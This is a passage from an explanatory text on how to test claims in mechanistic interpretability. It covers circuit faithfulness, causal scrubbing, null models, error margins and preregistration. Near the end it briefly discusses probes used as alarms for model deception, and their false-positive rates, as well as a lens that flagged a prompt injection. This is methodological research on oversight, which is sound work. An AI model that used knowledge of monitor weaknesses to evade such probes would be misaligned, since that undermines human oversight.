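Faithfulness can't detect backups. Suppose heads A and B both copy the right name, and either one alone produces a lead of 3.5. A circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful, and so is one that contains only B. The completeness test therefore removes the same components K from the circuit and from the model, and compares what remains:

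|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K in C

If a researcher removes A, the one-head circuit's lead falls to 0, but B keeps the model's lead at 3.5, so the circuit is incomplete.

A circuit is minimal if every component v in it matters. Removing B from a circuit of A and B changes nothing while A is there, so this test also allows other removals first:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| should be large for some K that leaves out v

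After head A has been removed, removing head B lowers the lead from 3.5 to 0, so B belongs in the circuit. Removing an irrelevant head would not change the lead, regardless of what else had been removed.

A circuit of 20 components has more than a million subsets, so researchers test only a few. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) removes one class of heads at a time, such as all those that copy names. This could miss components in different classes that compensate for each other.

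Real circuits rarely do well on all three tests. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin for the right answer. The researchers enlarged it to 189 heads, which did better on their own than the intact model. They call this circuit complete within the layers they studied, but under the 2022 definition a circuit is unfaithful if it does either better or worse than the model. Some of the heads it leaves out presumably work against the right answer, and a full account of the model's strategy would have to include them.

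The three scores measure which components matter, not what those components compute. A circuit for the champagne question could have perfect scores whether it first identifies France or produces the answer Paris directly.

### Testing a whole hypothesis

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a test of what the components compute. The researcher draws the proposed strategy as a diagram and matches each step to a part of the model. The diagram implies which internal values can be swapped for one another.

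In Redwood's example, the input is three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A of a network checks whether the first number is above 3, part B does the same for the second, and a later part checks whether either condition holds. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activity on one input should work just as well on the other. The third number shouldn't matter, so the researcher can replace any activity that depends only on that number with the corresponding activity from a random input. The algorithm works back from the output and makes as many permitted replacements as it can at once. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

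Suppose a researcher thinks that part P of a model holds the country in the champagne question. They run the question but replace P's activity with its activity from a question about Camembert, which is also French. They replace the activity that should be irrelevant, including any direct link from product to capital, with activity from questions about random products. Model A still answers Paris, but Model B doesn't, because its answer depended on the direct link.

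A hypothesis can pass this test without being specific. The hypothesis that the whole model matters, for example, allows no replacements, so performance can't fall. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many replacements the hypothesis allowed.

The test also checks only which inputs are equivalent for a given part, and Redwood Research acknowledges that this can't eliminate every wrong hypothesis. If all the questions ask for capitals, "P holds the country" and "P holds the answer" permit the same replacements, because each country has its own capital. Adding questions about languages distinguishes the two hypotheses, since P's activity from a question about the language of France should work in a question about its capital only if P holds the country. But no set of questions will distinguish "France" from a general "Frenchness" if the same products fall under both.

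### Several explanations with perfect scores

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether such tests ever single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could list and test all its possible circuits.

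Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for each in the network. They found implementations of both with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, each in more than one place.

An even smaller network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose it has two hidden units, and the answer is 1 if the output is above ½:

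| Inputs that are 1 | Unit p | Unit q | Output, p − 2q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two interpretations fit every row. In the first, p is on when its value is at least 1 and means "at least one input is 1", q means "both inputs are 1", and the output is "p but not q". In the second, p is on only when its value is exactly 1, so it already holds the answer and q is irrelevant.

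An intervention can distinguish these two interpretations. We run the network with both inputs on, but replace p with its value from a run with one input on. Then p and q are both 1, so the output is −1 and the answer is 0. The first interpretation predicts 0, while the second predicts 1. But in the network that Méloux and colleagues trained, two algorithms correctly predicted the result of every such swap.

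It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation can be tested on very few cases. An explanation of a language model can be tested on millions of questions, but the model also has far more components, and nobody can list all the explanations that would fit. Sutter and colleagues' proof that a sufficiently flexible map can match almost any algorithm to a network adds to the concern.

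A claim about a model's strategy can be sound even when several explanations fit the evidence. If ten circuits for the champagne question pass every test and all include France as an intermediate step, the claim that the model uses France is safe, even though nobody knows which circuit is right. If five of them lack that step, the evidence doesn't support the claim. Researchers who claim a strategy should therefore search for rival explanations that do equally well and report whether the claim holds in all of them.

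Méloux and colleagues also discuss dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique and requiring only that it let people predict or control the model. This standard is reasonable for many purposes, but meeting it doesn't imply that the model works the way the explanation describes.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should state the assumptions their causal claims depend on, which they call identification assumptions. Activation patching, for instance, assumes that the chosen components include every route to the answer, that the patch doesn't activate an unused route, and that the outcome measure captures the behaviour in question. In Makelov and colleagues' experiment, the second assumption failed. Lin and Liu point out that a high score doesn't test these assumptions.

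In an audit of ten well-known papers, none had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without distinguishing the score from the claim, and three more did so with caveats. The two that distinguished them, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, were both written to expose weaknesses in existing methods.

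A second audit covered 30 papers and again found none with a dedicated section on assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of them used a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how the auditors resolved disagreements between two coders. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell whether a paper had such a section. Finding none in 30 therefore adds little to finding none in ten. Lin and Liu chose the first ten papers deliberately and used a single coder, so the first audit doesn't provide a rate for the whole field either, though it does make it plausible that even prominent papers rarely list their assumptions.

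They propose a rule with five parts:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the method of identification that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
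5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions were false.

Lin and Liu acknowledge the objection that such sections could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to distinguish real tests from empty checklists. A stated assumption can also be false. But stating assumptions takes little work and helps other researchers see which experiment to try next. If the 2022 GPT-2 study had stated that its patches must not activate unused routes, readers would have known to check whether they did. The study did test the assumption that its circuit includes every route, under the name "completeness".

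### Comparing a trained network with random ones

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places in the brain without correcting for those that would seem to respond by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem, since several of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Their remedy is to run the whole analysis on many randomised copies of the network, called null models, and see how often they do as well as the trained one:

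p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high) / (number of null models + 1)

With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The trained network therefore has to beat all 20 to pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

Researchers compared probes of BERT with probes of random networks. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every trained layer did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were. A third test used a small Pythia model and probes that predict the location of a named place. The random networks in this test kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, and the trained model still did clearly better by its last layers.

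The sentiment result shows that this probe's success was not evidence of anything BERT had learned. BERT may still represent sentiment, since the experiment used only 1,000 sentences and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers. The choice of null model also matters, because randomising everything tests whether training contributed at all, while randomising everything except the word vectors tests whether the later layers contributed.

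Méloux and colleagues call this a very low bar. Model B would pass easily, because France should be easier to read from its hidden layers than from those of a random network.

They also recommend that researchers borrow preregistration from psychology, which means publishing the planned analysis before seeing the results. The case for it is strong in this field because researchers can look in so many places. If a test gives a false positive 5% of the time, about 36 of the 720 hidden representations in the earlier 60-layer example will pass by chance, and a researcher who reports only the best one will seem to have found something. Naming the layer and position in advance prevents this. Exploratory searches are still useful, but researchers have to use new data to confirm what they find.

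### How certain is a score?

Suppose a swap of France for another country gives the predicted answer in 35 of 50 independent trials. The success rate is 70%, but the true rate could be quite different. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that researchers report such scores with guaranteed margins of error. For any score between 0 and 1, the simplest 95% margin is

√(log(2/0.05) / 2n)

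where n is the number of trials and log is the natural logarithm. For 50 trials this is 19 percentage points, so the range is 51 to 89%. For 500 trials it is 64 to 76%.

This formula is valid only if the researcher fixed n beforehand. Someone who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good will report inflated scores. Asiaee therefore recommends confidence sequences, ranges that stay valid however often the researcher checks. The method also lets researchers test likely failures more heavily and then reweight the results, so the final score still applies to the original population of tests.

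Researchers must also state which inputs and which interventions the score covers. In one experiment, Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits and kept only the 256 most variable of the 512 units in one layer. The simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each test swapped about a tenth of those units between two images, but only 69% of the time when each test swapped about half. Reporting only the first figure would be accurate but misleading.

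A precise score may not show which mechanism the model uses. On the sentences about Mary and John, restoring three attention heads recovered 96.4% of GPT-2's ordinary behaviour, and restoring thirteen recovered 97.2%. Asiaee says the method reliably estimates a chosen quantity but can't establish whether the proposed explanation captures the causal structure.

### Deciding in advance what would count against a claim

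The proposal by Eftekharizadeh deals with claims about one particular variable, such as the misleading hint in the experiments described at the start. Each kind of evidence has an explanation in which the variable plays no part, so each needs its own control:

| Evidence | Explanation that doesn't involve the hint | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | These components matter for any text | Equally important components of the same type and layer |
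| Copying activity from the answer stage changes the explanation stage | Any foreign activity would do so | Activity from a run with a different hint |
| A direction in the model predicts the hint | The information is there but unused | A direction fitted to scrambled hint labels |

Copying activity from a run with the real hint moved the output by 0.194. In the second control, copying activity from a run with a different hint moved the output nearly as much, by 0.189. A researcher who reported only the first number could have taken it as evidence that the explanation stage was reusing the hint.

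Eftekharizadeh fixed the rules before looking at the test data. The layer had to be the one where the hint was easiest to read, regardless of what happened when it was edited. A result passed only if the control reproduced clearly less than half the effect. Each test set could be used only once.

The results for Llama 3.2 1B show the value of this. On the data used to choose the design, erasing the hint's direction had a small but statistically significant effect, which disappeared on the test data. Replacing the hint's direction in the same model passed the criterion, but a later check showed that this edit was about three times as large as the one for scrambled labels and twelve times as large as the one for a random direction. Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and the problem instead of changing the rule. Setting rules in advance makes it harder to pick favourable results, but a comparison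 can still have flaws that nobody anticipated.

Strict controls may also lead researchers to dismiss real effects. The largest effect of erasing the hint's direction was only about 0.3% of the effect of changing the hint itself. When effects are this small, a failed test is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

### Models with a known answer

These standards can't be used to measure how often a method is wrong, because nobody knows the true strategy of an ordinary language model. Researchers can measure this by building models whose strategy they know and testing the method on them. *Tracr* (2023) compiles readable code into the weights of a transformer, so an interpretability method is wrong if it produces a different algorithm from the one in the code.

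Compiled weights don't look like trained ones, and *Tracr*'s developers expect that it will never compile a full language model. *InterpBench* (2024) tries to provide more realistic weights by training transformers so that intervening on their parts has the same effects as intervening on the matching parts of a compiled model. It includes 85 of these transformers, plus one trained to follow a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit for the Mary and John task.

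To measure error rates for the champagne question, a researcher could train some models to go through the country and others to link products directly to capitals, then give them to colleagues who don't know which is which. The false-positive rate is the share of direct-link models that the colleagues classify as two-step. These error rates may not apply to mechanisms that nobody planted. For example, Liu and Chen's check for unused routes detected most planted routes of one kind but almost none of another.

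### When detection is enough

Few published results would meet all these standards, and many useful ones don't need to. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda considers the Jacobian lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. In one of Anthropic's case studies, the lens suggested that the model interpreted its input as a prompt injection, an explanation that Nanda says would not have come to mind on a first reading. Such a suggestion can be valuable even if most of the lens's suggestions are wrong, as long as someone tests it. Nanda also argues that unreliable methods can confirm one another's results, though this works only to the extent that the methods make different mistakes.

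There is some evidence against relying on these tools even for this. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools that read the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. A tool could still help researchers find a good hypothesis without improving predictions on average, so this result doesn't directly contradict Nanda. But it means researchers should compare any such tool with reading the transcript alone.

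If a probe used as an alarm flags deception reliably, its users don't need to know how the model produces deception or whether the probe detects a cause or a by-product, but they need to know its error rates in realistic conditions. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations involve deception, and the probe flags 95% of them but also 1% of the rest. It will raise about 10,000 alarms, of which 95 are correct. That may be very useful if each alarm leads to a quick second check, but an alarm alone would be far too weak a basis for accusing a model of deception. Nanda expects the lens to produce many false positives when used as an alarm too.

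Detection alone is enough when a probe is used in conditions similar to those it was tested in. The probe that separated types of reasoning with 100% accuracy may have done so by recognising the benchmark, so it would work well on those benchmarks but might fail on others. Knowing what a probe responds to helps predict when it will stop working. A claim about why a model acted as it did is causal, so it requires evidence about the mechanism.

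### What the champagne claims would need

Suppose a researcher wants to establish the five claims from the first section for food and drink from forty countries. They write questions about each country's capital, language and currency, and set half the countries aside. They use the other half to choose the method, layer and token position, write down their predictions, and then test them once on the countries they set aside. The evidence each claim needs builds on the evidence for the previous claim.

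1. France is decodable. The knowledge check is to ask the model where each product comes from. A lens or probe should find the country much more often for products the model knows. The shortcut control is to run the same method on the word vectors alone and on networks with random weights. This claim needs no intervention. The main rival explanation is that the probe worked out the country itself, so the researcher should also teach the model about invented products with randomly assigned countries, and predict that the probe will find those too. A second reading method and new wordings would provide replication.

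2. Changing it changes the output. The researcher uses questions whose facts the model knows and removes the direction for France. The prediction is that Paris becomes less likely by more than a stated amount. The shortcut control is a direction fitted to scrambled country labels, with an edit of the same size. The rival explanation is general damage, which would also spoil answers to unrelated questions. The effect should recur on new products and with a direction found in another way.

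3. It plays the role of the country. The knowledge check now has to include the replacement countries, since a model that doesn't know Japan's capital can't answer Tokyo. Swapping France for Italy should change the capital to Rome and the language to Italian but leave the currency as the euro, while swapping in Japan should change all three. The shortcut control, which guards against overlap between the vectors for Italy and Rome, is to check that the country swap works at layers where swapping the answers directly doesn't yet. The rival explanation is a route the model doesn't normally use, which the researcher can look for in unusual activity after the edit. Another method of representing the countries should give the same results.

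4. The two-step procedure accounts for the answers. The researcher needs a circuit that is faithful and complete, and a causal scrubbing test in which the link from product to capital comes from random products. Questions whose product and capital rarely appear together in text provide the shortcut control. A further intervention is to train the model to believe that the capital of France is Lyon, and to check with a direct question that it has learned this. The two-step route predicts that the answer to the champagne question becomes Lyon, while a direct association predicts that it stays Paris. A model that adds "Frenchness" to "capital" might also switch to Lyon, so the comparison of layers from claim 3 is still necessary. Other researchers should look for different circuits that pass the same tests and see whether they go through the country as well.

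5. It does so across the stated range. The researcher draws products at random from the whole range, reports how many failed the knowledge check, and gives a margin of error for every score. The prediction is that the interventions will work at about the same rate for famous and obscure products, in every wording. The rival explanation is a mixture, with direct associations for famous products such as champagne and two steps for the rest, so the shortcut control is to report the two groups separately. Another team should repeat the work with its own questions. A claim about language models in general also needs other models, since the two-hop result that held in Claude came out differently in Qwen.
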